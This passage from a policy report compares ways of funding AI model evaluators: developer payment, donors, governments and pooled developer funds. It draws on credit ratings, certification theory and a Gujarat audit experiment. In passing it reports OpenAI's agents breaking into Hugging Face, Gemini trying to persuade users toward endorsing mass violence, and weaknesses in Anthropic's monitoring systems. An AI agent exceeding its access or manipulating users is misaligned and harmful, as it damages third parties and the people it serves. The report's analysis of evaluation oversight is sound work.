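To apply this to a hypothetical AI evaluator, suppose a favourable report brings it $300,000 in profit, its private findings are right 90% of the time, and a ruined reputation would cost it $5 million. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of failing publicly, the expected cost of a false report is 0.9 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $450,000. That is more than the profit, so the evaluator stays honest. If that chance is only 1%, the expected cost falls to $45,000 and the evaluator does better by inflating its report.

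Repeat business strengthens the incentive to inflate. If pleasing the developer secures five such contracts, F rises to $1.5 million, and the evaluator has a reason to inflate unless the chance of a visible failure is at least one in three. Reputation may therefore deter inflated results quite well when customers test the claim every day, such as how accurately a model reads invoices, but it is a poor deterrent when the claim concerns a disaster that will probably never happen even if the model is unsafe.

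Reputation also restrains rating agencies less in good times, when few investments fail and more investors take ratings at face value. Adding a second agency could tell investors more, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating. Bolton and colleagues found that in a wide range of cases this second effect is stronger, and the market works better with a single agency.

They also examined a reform from 2008, when Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the three main agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront, whatever the rating. In their theory, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop around for a better one. Preventing that requires publishing every rating an issuer requests, and even this fails if issuers can informally find out what rating to expect before making a formal request. Agencies that are paid regardless may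 also put less effort into rating accurately, so somebody has to check their methods.

The Illinois rules on payment and publication include part of this remedy, but a developer could still talk to several auditors and hire the one whose early remarks it liked best.

### Why a certifier may reveal very little

An evaluator can serve its clients without exaggerating, by telling the public almost nothing. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier that learns each seller's quality and decides what to disclose. In the markets he considered, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains.

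The five developers from the earlier example, with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, show why. Customers pay each developer in proportion to the score they expect it to have. Suppose one certifier serves all five at no cost to itself and charges fees measured in the same points as the scores.

| What the certificate shows | Fee in points | Scores of developers that buy | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
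| The exact score, at one fee for all | 30 | 90, 70 and 50 | 90 |
| Only that the developer has a certificate | 40 | All five | 200 |
| The exact score, at a fee that rises with it | 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 | All five | 200 |

If the certifier reveals exact scores and charges every developer the same fee, the most it can earn is 90 points, because weak developers won't pay to reveal their low scores. It can earn more than twice as much by selling a certificate that shows no score. When every developer has one, customers expect the average score of 50, and they assume that any developer without one must be the one that scored lowest, at 10. Each developer therefore pays 40 points to avoid being taken for the weakest, and customers learn nothing from the certificates.

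The last row complicates the case for banning fees that depend on the result. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, proved that a certifier restricted to a flat fee can earn as much as one whose fee depends on the result, but only by disclosing less. Lawmakers who impose a flat fee to stop inflated reports may therefore get vaguer ones. A ban still seems sensible, because its purpose is to prevent lies and the proof assumes that the certifier never lies. But it should come with a rule about what the report must contain.

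Real certifiers often behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products for safety, gives participating firms a pass/fail label and typically keeps the exact results confidential. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label also shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, compulsory for large appliances, gives the actual energy use.

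The result is similar when sellers choose the test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) concluded that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard.

These results concern certifiers that maximise profit, so they have little bearing on a nonprofit such as METR, which wants people to read the details. They are more worrying for a commercial firm that audits compliance. Competition might help, since Lizzeri found that rival certifiers can end up revealing everything. Bolton and colleagues were more pessimistic about competition because, in their model, agencies can lie and some investors believe whatever the agencies report.

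### The argument that sellers should pay

There is a serious case that a market is better informed when the seller pays for certification than when the buyer does. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares two markets that differ only in who can buy a certificate.

The lack of a test counts against a product when the seller could have bought one, as in the unravelling argument, but not when only buyers can order tests, because an untested product may then be good or bad. Buyer payment also gives the certifier a perverse incentive, because it profits from buyers' uncertainty. A bank that is 95% sure a model is reliable will pay little for a test, while a bank that thinks the odds are even will pay much more. In the theory, the certifier therefore sets its price to keep buyers as unsure as possible.

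Certifiers also earn more when sellers pay, so the market tends to adopt seller-paid certification without a regulator requiring it. In the car industry, suppliers rather than manufacturers request about 80% of the tests on modules.

However, buyer payment can be better for society if someone subsidises the certifier so that buyers pay less than a test costs, because occasional checks are enough to discipline weak sellers and fewer tests take place. A donor who wanted readers to pay for AI evaluations could cite this as a reason to cover part of the price.

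How much of this carries over to AI depends on the assumptions:

- The certifier is honest. This sets aside the main objection to developer-pays. Stahl and Strausz are open about it, and conclude that a switch to buyer payment makes sense only if the seller's influence over the certifier is a significantly worse problem than the buyer's.
- The seller already knows the quality of its product. A developer knows more than its customers do, but outside evaluators sometimes find dangers that it had missed.
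- Certification is voluntary. This fits California. It won't fit Illinois from 2028, when having an audit will show only that the developer obeyed the law.
- Buyers care about what the certificate measures. As with unravelling, this holds for errors on invoices but mostly not for dangers to outsiders.

So the argument works best for reports on reliability that business customers read, and poorly for tests of catastrophic risk.

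### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings offer the best-known natural experiment. Investors originally paid for them. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. In the four years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*).

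Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After bond issuers began paying S&P instead, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. Bonds in general becoming safer can't explain this, because both agencies were rating the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, among bonds that were expected to bring it higher fees or had lower credit quality.

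But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than agencies paid by investors, and reinterpreted the rise in ratings as a sign of better information. One possible reason is that issuers share more financial information with an agency they pay. That could explain higher ratings for risky bonds, where extra information is most useful, but it doesn't as easily explain why ratings rose with the expected fee.

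By contrast, Jess Cornaggia and Kimberly Cornaggia found in 2013 that Moody's was slower to warn of approaching defaults than Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by its subscribers. Moody's ratings were also more stable, which some investors value. The two agencies differ in their methods as well as their customers, so this comparison isolates the effect of payment less cleanly than S&P's switch does.

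The evidence on complex mortgage products is more damaging to the rating agencies. Bolton and colleagues cite studies that found agencies often adjusted the output of their own risk models, usually upwards, and rated large issuers' products more favourably. Another study they cite found that issuers were more likely to stay with an agency that had given them a favourable early rating.

Ratings paid for by investors can also be biased. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position their client held, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. A bank that has built its systems around one AI model might similarly prefer to hear that the model is safe.

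Who pays may not be the main problem. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that credit ratings were distorted less by who paid for them than by regulators' reliance on them, for example in deciding how much capital a bank needs. When regulators use ratings this way, a rating can be worth buying for the legal advantage it brings, even if nobody believes it.

### Audits of large online platforms

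The European Union's Digital Services Act uses a similar model for large online platforms and search engines. Companies whose services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year, and they choose and pay the auditor themselves.

The Act tries to limit the resulting bias. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit. The platform has to change auditors after ten consecutive years. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the platform must publish the report, although it can remove confidential material.

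Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, and auditors found that some platforms had failed particular duties. Payment by the platform therefore doesn't prevent all criticism. But nobody knows what an auditor chosen by someone else would have found on the same platforms, so the reports can't show how much bias remains.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's payments to testers

In the best-known AI case, Epoch AI released its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the funding at around the same time. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

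Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Epoch AI has since published the terms of ownership and access, and it can use the solutions it holds back to check for an unfair advantage.

The funding didn't stop Epoch AI from publishing an unflattering result in April 2025, when the public version of o3 scored about 10% in its test, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and of the problem set, and probably more computing power, so the gap doesn't prove that the 25% was false. The damage came mostly from keeping the funding secret, because readers couldn't take the relationship into account when they saw the December score.

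OpenAI set out its general policy in November 2025. It offers to pay its outside evaluators or to cover their cost of using its models, and some decline. No payment depends on the result, which meets the condition in the Cuomo agreement, but OpenAI still decides whom to hire and whether to hire them again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* observes that developers also largely control what an evaluator assesses and how people interpret the findings. The embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026 are meant to limit some of that control.

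### How far credit ratings resemble AI evaluations

AI evaluators have even fewer possible customers than rating agencies had. Bolton and colleagues cite figures from the US financial regulator showing that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage deals. Only about half that many companies signed the White House accord. AI evaluation is therefore closer to the mortgage market of the 2000s, where ratings failed worst, than to the corporate bond market of the 1970s, which had many more issuers.

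On the other hand, AI evaluations mostly have no pass mark, so a developer gains less from a slightly better report than a bond issuer can from a slightly better rating. Some investors are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds, so a small upgrade can open up a large market. When OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht noted that no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular results before release. The Illinois audits won't introduce a minimum safety score either. A slightly better report would matter more to a developer if a law or an insurer set a threshold.

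The direction of the bias is also less predictable. Bond issuers all want higher ratings, but Leicht argues that AI developers can benefit from alarming findings, because a model that could help with a cyberattack sounds impressive. An evaluator eager to please might exaggerate what a model can do while judging its safeguards too leniently. Readers who look only for undue reassurance would miss the exaggeration.

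Before the 1970s, credit rating agencies rated bonds without taking the issuer's money, and S&P's switch to charging issuers shows what changed when they started. An experiment with factory pollution audits in Gujarat is the cleanest test of changing both who picks an auditor and who pays it. The comparison with AI is weakest on access, because an evaluator that refuses a developer's money still has to worry that the developer won't give it access to the next model.

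## When donors or governments pay

An evaluator that refuses developers' money needs another source of funding. METR relies mostly on donors, and the UK AI Security Institute relies on taxpayers. Under either arrangement, a developer can't punish an unfavorable report by taking its fees to another firm. But donors and governments have their own interests, and they can also withdraw their funding.

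### METR's income and its rules on gifts

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and earned nothing from selling services, according to figures from its US tax filing on ProPublica's page *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It spent $8.2 million, and the remaining $5.4 million would have covered about eight more months of work at that year's rate of spending, which gives it some protection if a donor leaves.

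METR's first very large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts the grant at about $17 million, part of a $38 million award shared with the research organisation RAND. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. That would pay for 47 evaluations at the hypothetical price of $1.5 million each if METR did nothing else. The 2024 and 2026 figures aren't directly comparable, because the commitments are promises that may cover several years.

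METR also names Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool gifts from many people. Its list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether the largest donor supplies 5% of the budget or 50%. Epoch AI, by contrast, lists every donation of $70,000 or more.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a fundraising post by METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes, describes an earlier policy that allowed gifts from AI companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since some of these employees are now rich and worried about AI.

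METR still accepts free tokens, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to Barnes, several developers provided free access even when METR wasn't evaluating their models. Losing that access would therefore disrupt much of METR's work beyond its next report.

Donors can reduce this dependence by paying for model usage in cash. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for its computing budget in July 2026. In the invented example, paying for usage would add $300,000 to the donor's bill.

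### Work that no customer would order

Donations let an evaluator test models whose developers never asked for a test. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its 2025 reports on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. Anyone can download those models, so METR could test them without the developers' money or permission.

Donors can also pay for investigations where payment from the developer would look especially bad. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help write the report on what happened. METR said it took no payment for this, according to CNBC. That gives readers one less reason to distrust the report, but it also means charitable donations paid for part of a very rich company's accident investigation.

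Some of this work leads developers to change their models. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked to do so directly. It is hard to think of a customer who would have paid for that test. After the finding, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. It was asking for donations to FAR.AI at the time, so it had a reason to pick a success.

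### When a donor owns part of the developer

A donor may have a stake in the result. In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately depends on Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropic money includes shares in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the claim but does not verify it.

Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. It valued the shares at $500 million that November and later estimated the holding at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion.

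The connection to METR is much less certain. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, but neither organisation appears on METR's public list of supporters. The list ends with "many others", so either could still be a supporter. The connection to Epoch AI is better documented, and is probably the better one to examine first for this conflict. Epoch AI's own list shows $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

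Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, added that they had not gone to Coefficient Giving. The Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax filing doesn't show where the shares are held. According to Protos, the filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but groups private investments into general categories and doesn't name Anthropic. METR says in its conflict-of-interest policy that it strives for "broad and independent funders".

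Moskovitz's reply deals with personal enrichment, but even if nobody gets richer, a foundation has a financial interest in how much it can give away. If a damaging report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a $7 billion holding would lose $70 million, almost as much as METR's six months of commitments.

Bass's argument needs evidence that a donor affected a report, though, and a chain of shareholdings shows only that the donor had an interest. METR has published weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring systems, which a donor trying to protect its shares would hardly have wanted. Those findings don't prove that METR's other reports are as critical as they should be.

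Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR's ban on gifts from employees follows similar reasoning, but an outside investor can own far more of a developer than most employees do. An evaluator could ask each large donor whether it owns shares in a frontier developer and publish the answer with the size of the gift. This would cost almost nothing, though a few donors might give elsewhere.

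### Friends and shared offices

Refusing a developer's money doesn't remove personal ties to its staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". In the same disclosure, METR says it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff.

SE Gyges thinks this understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and by that standard METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Donors can also have personal ties to the companies being evaluated. A commenter quoted by Protos pointed out that Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive, is married to a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

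METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't make evaluators more willing to embarrass a friend. The accountants' rule works because there are plenty of accountants. If only a few hundred people can evaluate frontier AI systems and most of them know each other, a rule that strict would leave almost nobody to do the work. A more practical rule would keep an employee off evaluations of companies where a partner, housemate or close friend works, though even that could be awkward for METR because it is so small.

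SE Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. More donations could make METR large enough, but they wouldn't stop Anthropic from revoking its authority.

### Donors leave, and they choose the topics

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending its owners' philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this ended about $32 million a year in grants for AI safety. It also estimates that money from Good Ventures makes up 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. These figures are rough, but Coefficient Giving has itself said that the field needs more funders.

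Losing a donor that supplies half of an evaluator's income would hurt the evaluator as much as losing a developer that supplies the same share. But a developer may leave because it dislikes a report, while a donor is more likely to leave because it has lost its money or found a cause it prefers. The evaluator can't prevent the donor from leaving in either case by being lenient.

Donors also decide what evaluators study. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) justified a call for proposals on capability evaluations partly by pointing to "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees to take a step such as pausing training if its model reaches a certain level of ability. Such commitments need accurate tests of what a model can do, but not of whether it treats job applicants fairly, so an evaluator specialising in hiring would have found less to apply for.

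*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that independent evaluation is exposed to "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. Donor funding is one plausible cause of ideological capture. If most of the money comes from people who share one view of which AI risks matter, evaluators with other views will struggle to get started, even if no donor interferes with a report.

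The terms of a gift can limit this influence. In late 2025, METR told donors that each of its three main programmes, on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, could use about $5 million in 2026. A donor who paid for only one would partly decide which kind of work grew. An unrestricted gift leaves that decision to the evaluator. METR's *Why donate?* says gifts made through its recommended website are unrestricted, and the $22.7 million for Epoch AI was also general support.

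### What government institutes spend and test

A government can pay for evaluation without doing the testing itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways of developing evaluations: a government does it alone, works with contractors, gives grants to outside groups, or leaves it to AI companies. The paper proposes first asking who is capable of developing a particular evaluation and then who is suitable. A developer may know the most about its own model and still be a bad choice because it has a conflict of interest.

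The UK AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Its forerunner started in 2023 with £100 million. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work within the Commerce Department. Congress provided up to $10 million to set up its predecessor in 2024, enough for six of the invented evaluations. These starting sums are old and had to cover research and administration, so they are a poor guide to what either government now spends on testing. Judging by the American sum, though, a public evaluator can be small, since METR raised seven times as much in six months of 2026.

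The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, buys much of its expertise. METR has a contract to advise it on assessing the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Donors can also subsidise the office's work. Founders Pledge says the office lacks the capacity to enforce the Act's safety standards, and recommends grants to two nonprofits: $500,000 to FAR.AI for manipulation tests that a consortium is developing for the office, and $200,000 to Apart Research to run manipulation evaluations for six months.

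Government money also supports at least one donor-funded evaluator, since METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. Donor-funded evaluators and public institutes may therefore be less separate than they look.

None of the three public bodies is known to charge developers a fee for testing. This makes it easier for a developer to agree to a test, but taxpayers pay for the test even when the developer obstructs it.

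### Public money doesn't guarantee access

The British institute's attempt to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how little a government can do without legal powers. The institute couldn't verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and pointed out that companies don't have to listen to the institutes that test their models.

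A public budget pays for skilled evaluators, but they still can't test a safeguard if the developer finishes it too late or doesn't let them see it. When this happens with an OpenAI model, OpenAI's word may not be the only evidence, since other evaluators also test its models. The European Commission is better placed because the AI Act lets it evaluate a model itself.

Governments hold classified knowledge about nuclear, biological and other weapons, so their staff can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build one. A private evaluator may not be allowed to know the correct answer, no matter how much money donors give it.

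### Pay, politics and secrecy

Governments often can't match what developers pay. Suppose a public institute spends $200,000 a year on each employee instead of the $450,000 in the invented example. Six people working for four months would then cost $400,000 instead of $900,000, and the whole evaluation would cost $1.0 million. But the lower pay makes hiring harder. If the institute fills only three of the six posts, the same work takes eight months, and the developer may have released another model by then.

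Elections can also change what an institute does. In 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute got its current name the same year, under a new administration. Esposito and Zhang also mention the revocation of the 2023 executive order that included provisions on safety evaluations. A large donor might change its mind just as suddenly, but an evaluator with twenty donors is unlikely to lose them all at once.

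A government may also go easy on its own country's companies, particularly if it wants them to build data centres or win a race with a rival. CNBC reported that President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing". Under such a president, an American institute might find it easier to publish criticism of a Chinese model than of an American one. In September 2025, the American centre published a long, critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The criticism may have been fair, but a public funder can still affect which evaluations people see by choosing whose models to examine in public.

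Secrecy is the other common problem. The British and American institutes have published some results, including a joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. However, an institute that tests an unreleased model has good reason to tell the developer about a flaw before anyone else, and it can't publish classified findings. In the EU, the reports developers prepare under the Code of Practice go mainly to the AI Office.

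A secret report can still be worth paying for. In the invented example, the $2.0 million benefit to outsiders depends on the developer fixing the flaw, and that benefit alone exceeds the $1.5 million cost. If the developer ignores the report, most of this benefit disappears, and outsiders won't know to object. A government could reduce this risk by publishing the name of every model it has tested and whether the developer fixed the problems, without describing them.

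### Evaluation as public measurement

The economic case for public funding treats evaluation as a kind of measurement that everyone relies on. Esposito and Zhang describe how a benchmark wears out from year to year with an equation that simplifies to

Bₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Bₜ + A.

Here Bₜ is the benchmark's validity in year t, δ is the share of it lost in a year, and A is the validity that new work adds. If a single grant pays to build a benchmark that starts at 100 and loses 40% a year (an invented rate), its validity falls to 60 after one year and 36 after two without further work. Keeping it at 100 requires new work that adds 40 every year.

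A permanent public budget suits third-party evaluation much better than a donor's one-off gift. Esposito and Zhang call for sustained "public or quasi-public investment", with governance independent of the companies being evaluated. Their argument doesn't strictly require a government, since a large endowment could also provide steady money.

Public funding won't stop companies from trying to influence evaluations. According to the same paper, a company has more reason to influence a benchmark's design when more depends on the scores, and it may do so by getting certain questions included and others left out. A benchmark that a regulator uses to decide whether a model may be sold would matter far more to developers than an academic one, so they would lobby harder over what it contains. The case for public money therefore depends on how well the benchmark is protected from that lobbying.

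Governments and developers could split the cost of evaluation, as governments and companies do for some other kinds of measurement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, maintains reference standards at public expense and charges companies to calibrate their instruments. In the invented example, the public could pay the $650,000 to build the test suite, and each developer could pay the $850,000 to test its model. If the suite lasted for five models, developers would pay $4.25 million of the $4.9 million total, or 87%.

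Developers might not agree to this voluntarily. In the example, the evaluation is worth $600,000 to the developer, so the developer would pay $850,000 only if a law, an insurer or a large customer required it.

### Should taxpayers pay for rich companies' tests?

One objection to public funding is that Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, can afford a $1.5 million evaluation. Taxpayers would pay a cost created by the company's product, and the company would gain a more trusted model for free.

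This objection is partly right. In the invented example, if the five million people outside the market pay for the evaluation through their taxes, each pays 30 cents and gets 40 cents of benefit. The evaluation is therefore worth buying even for people who never use the model. But their combined net gain is only $0.5 million, while the developer and its customers receive $1.6 million and pay nothing.

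A government can correct this by charging for the test. A compulsory fee of $600,000 would take back the developer's entire gain and cut each taxpayer's share to 18 cents. Paying the fee wouldn't give the developer a client's influence as long as the government set the amount in advance and chose the evaluator. The objection is therefore a good argument against free government testing, but a weak one against government testing in general.

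Donors can't impose a fee on AI companies, so when charity pays for evaluations, it is harder to prevent the companies from benefiting without paying. Taxpayers may also bear part of the cost, because donations to METR are tax-deductible in the United States. If a donor saves 30 cents in tax for each dollar given (another invented rate), taxpayers bear $450,000 of a $1.5 million gift, but the donor alone decides what the gift funds.

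| Invented example | Donor or taxpayers pay | Developer pays | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor pays for everything | $1.5 million | $0 | The donor, or the developer by refusing access |
| Donor pays, model usage is free | $1.2 million | $300,000 in credits | The donor, or the developer by withdrawing access or credits |
| Government pays for everything | $1.5 million | $0 | The government, or the developer if no law compels access |
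| Government pays and charges a fee | $900,000 | $600,000 | The government, or the developer if no law compels access |
| Government builds the tests, developer pays to use them | $650,000 | $850,000 | The government, or the developer if no law compels access |

Some of these parties can cut off an evaluation much faster than others. A donor that has already transferred the money can't stop this year's evaluation, but it can refuse to fund the next one. A legislature usually has to wait for the next budget. A developer can end a test of an unreleased model in an afternoon by switching off the evaluator's access, and the $1.5 million will then have paid for an unfinished report.

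## When developers pay into a common fund

If developers pay into a common fund and a separate body spends the money, the companies that create the risk still pay for evaluation, but none of them can reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. No such fund yet sends evaluators to examine its contributors' frontier models, so the evidence comes from other industries.

Two proposals describe a common fund for AI evaluation in some detail. Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026, proposes a "fund administrator" that would collect and spend the money under a new law.

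### Setting up the fund

Koivula and Tlaie would start the fund with the leading AI companies and also accept donations. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, could recruit the founding members and provide the first money. Their plan doesn't require developers to join, whereas *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that legislators make frontier developers pay in advance and eventually also charge the businesses that use their models.

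The fund then needs a formula for each developer's contribution. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05% of what each company invests in equipment and buildings for general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Five companies paying the low end of that range would raise $50 million a year, and the total would grow with the industry. But a developer that rents its computers may invest little in equipment and so owe little, and a company whose data centres also run other software would argue about how much of their cost to count.

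*Key Institutional Considerations* instead proposes basing the fee on how much work the evaluation is expected to take, given factors such as how many model families a developer has and how hard they are to assess, with a sliding scale for smaller companies. Developers would then pay for the testing their models require, but they would also have a reason to describe a new model as a minor update.

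In Koivula and Tlaie's plan, an independent nonprofit would hold the money and take advice from industry and civil society. They think this would help with the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool resources. *Key Institutional Considerations* instead proposes an administrator that neither developers nor evaluators would help govern. It would sit under the body that licenses evaluators but be governed separately. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and the fees.

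The fund also has to match evaluators with developers. Koivula and Tlaie say only that the fund should select and pay evaluators, and move them to another developer after a set period. In the later proposal, evaluators bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first rejects technically weak bids, then compares the prices of the rest. A developer may object that an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.

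The fund pays the evaluator at agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection, handing over evidence that others can inspect, and submitting the final assessment. The administrator checks that qualified people did the work and that they followed the approved plan or justified any changes. It doesn't need to see the findings. The evaluator earns no more for a favourable result or for a long list of failures.

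Payment by milestone could be hard on small evaluators. In the hypothetical $1.5 million evaluation, salaries come to $225,000 a month. If data collection takes two months, the evaluator has to cover $450,000 in salaries before the first payment arrives. METR could manage that, but a new firm might not, so the fund should probably pay part of the fee when the contract is signed.

*Key Institutional Considerations* divides the fund's money into five accounts:

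- The core account pays for the evaluations.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and for investigating incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator can block this work.
- Another account gives open grants for shared testing methods, training and new evaluators.
- A reporting account pays for publishing combined findings.
- An administrative account covers staff, security, appeals and audits of the fund itself.

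The paper doesn't suggest how much to put in each.

### Splitting a $36 million bill

Suppose a fund pays for 20 evaluations a year at an invented price of $1.5 million each, or $30 million in total. Adding 20% for a reserve and administration brings this to $36 million. If the 12 developers in the scheme have combined annual revenue of $180 billion, a levy of 0.02% of revenue would cover this.

The table compares this levy with two alternatives, for a developer that earns $60 billion and one that earns $600 million. In the mixed version, each developer pays $600,000 for every evaluation of its own models, and a smaller levy on revenue raises the remaining $24 million. The large developer has four evaluations in the year and the small one has one.

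| Invented levy | Developer earning $60 billion | Developer earning $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% of revenue | $12 million (0.02% of revenue) | $120,000 (0.02%) |
| Equal shares | $3 million (0.005%) | $3 million (0.5%) |
| Mixed | $10.4 million (0.017%) | $680,000 (0.11%) |

Equal shares are simple, but the small developer would pay 25 times as much as under the revenue levy. Under the levy, the large developer would pay $12 million even though its four evaluations cost $6 million, so it would complain about subsidising its rivals. The complaint is reasonable, although more people probably use its models and would suffer if they failed.

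The mixed version seems fairest, because each developer contributes roughly what its own evaluations are worth to it (the $600,000 from the earlier example) and the rest depends on its size. But this version brings back some of the incentive to avoid being evaluated.

Legislators would also have to define revenue. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and a levy on its total revenue would make it pay for much of the fund. A developer that gives its models away might have almost no revenue, even if those models need as much testing as anyone else's. These arguments would be about how to divide a total that is small by the industry's standards.

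### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on pooled payment involved factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year, and at first each plant hired and paid its own auditor. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that arrangement for some of the plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

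The old system already had safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed certification, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

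The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for this kind of audit. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
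3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

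The researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

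The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement can't come only from better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the new system's particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

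The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

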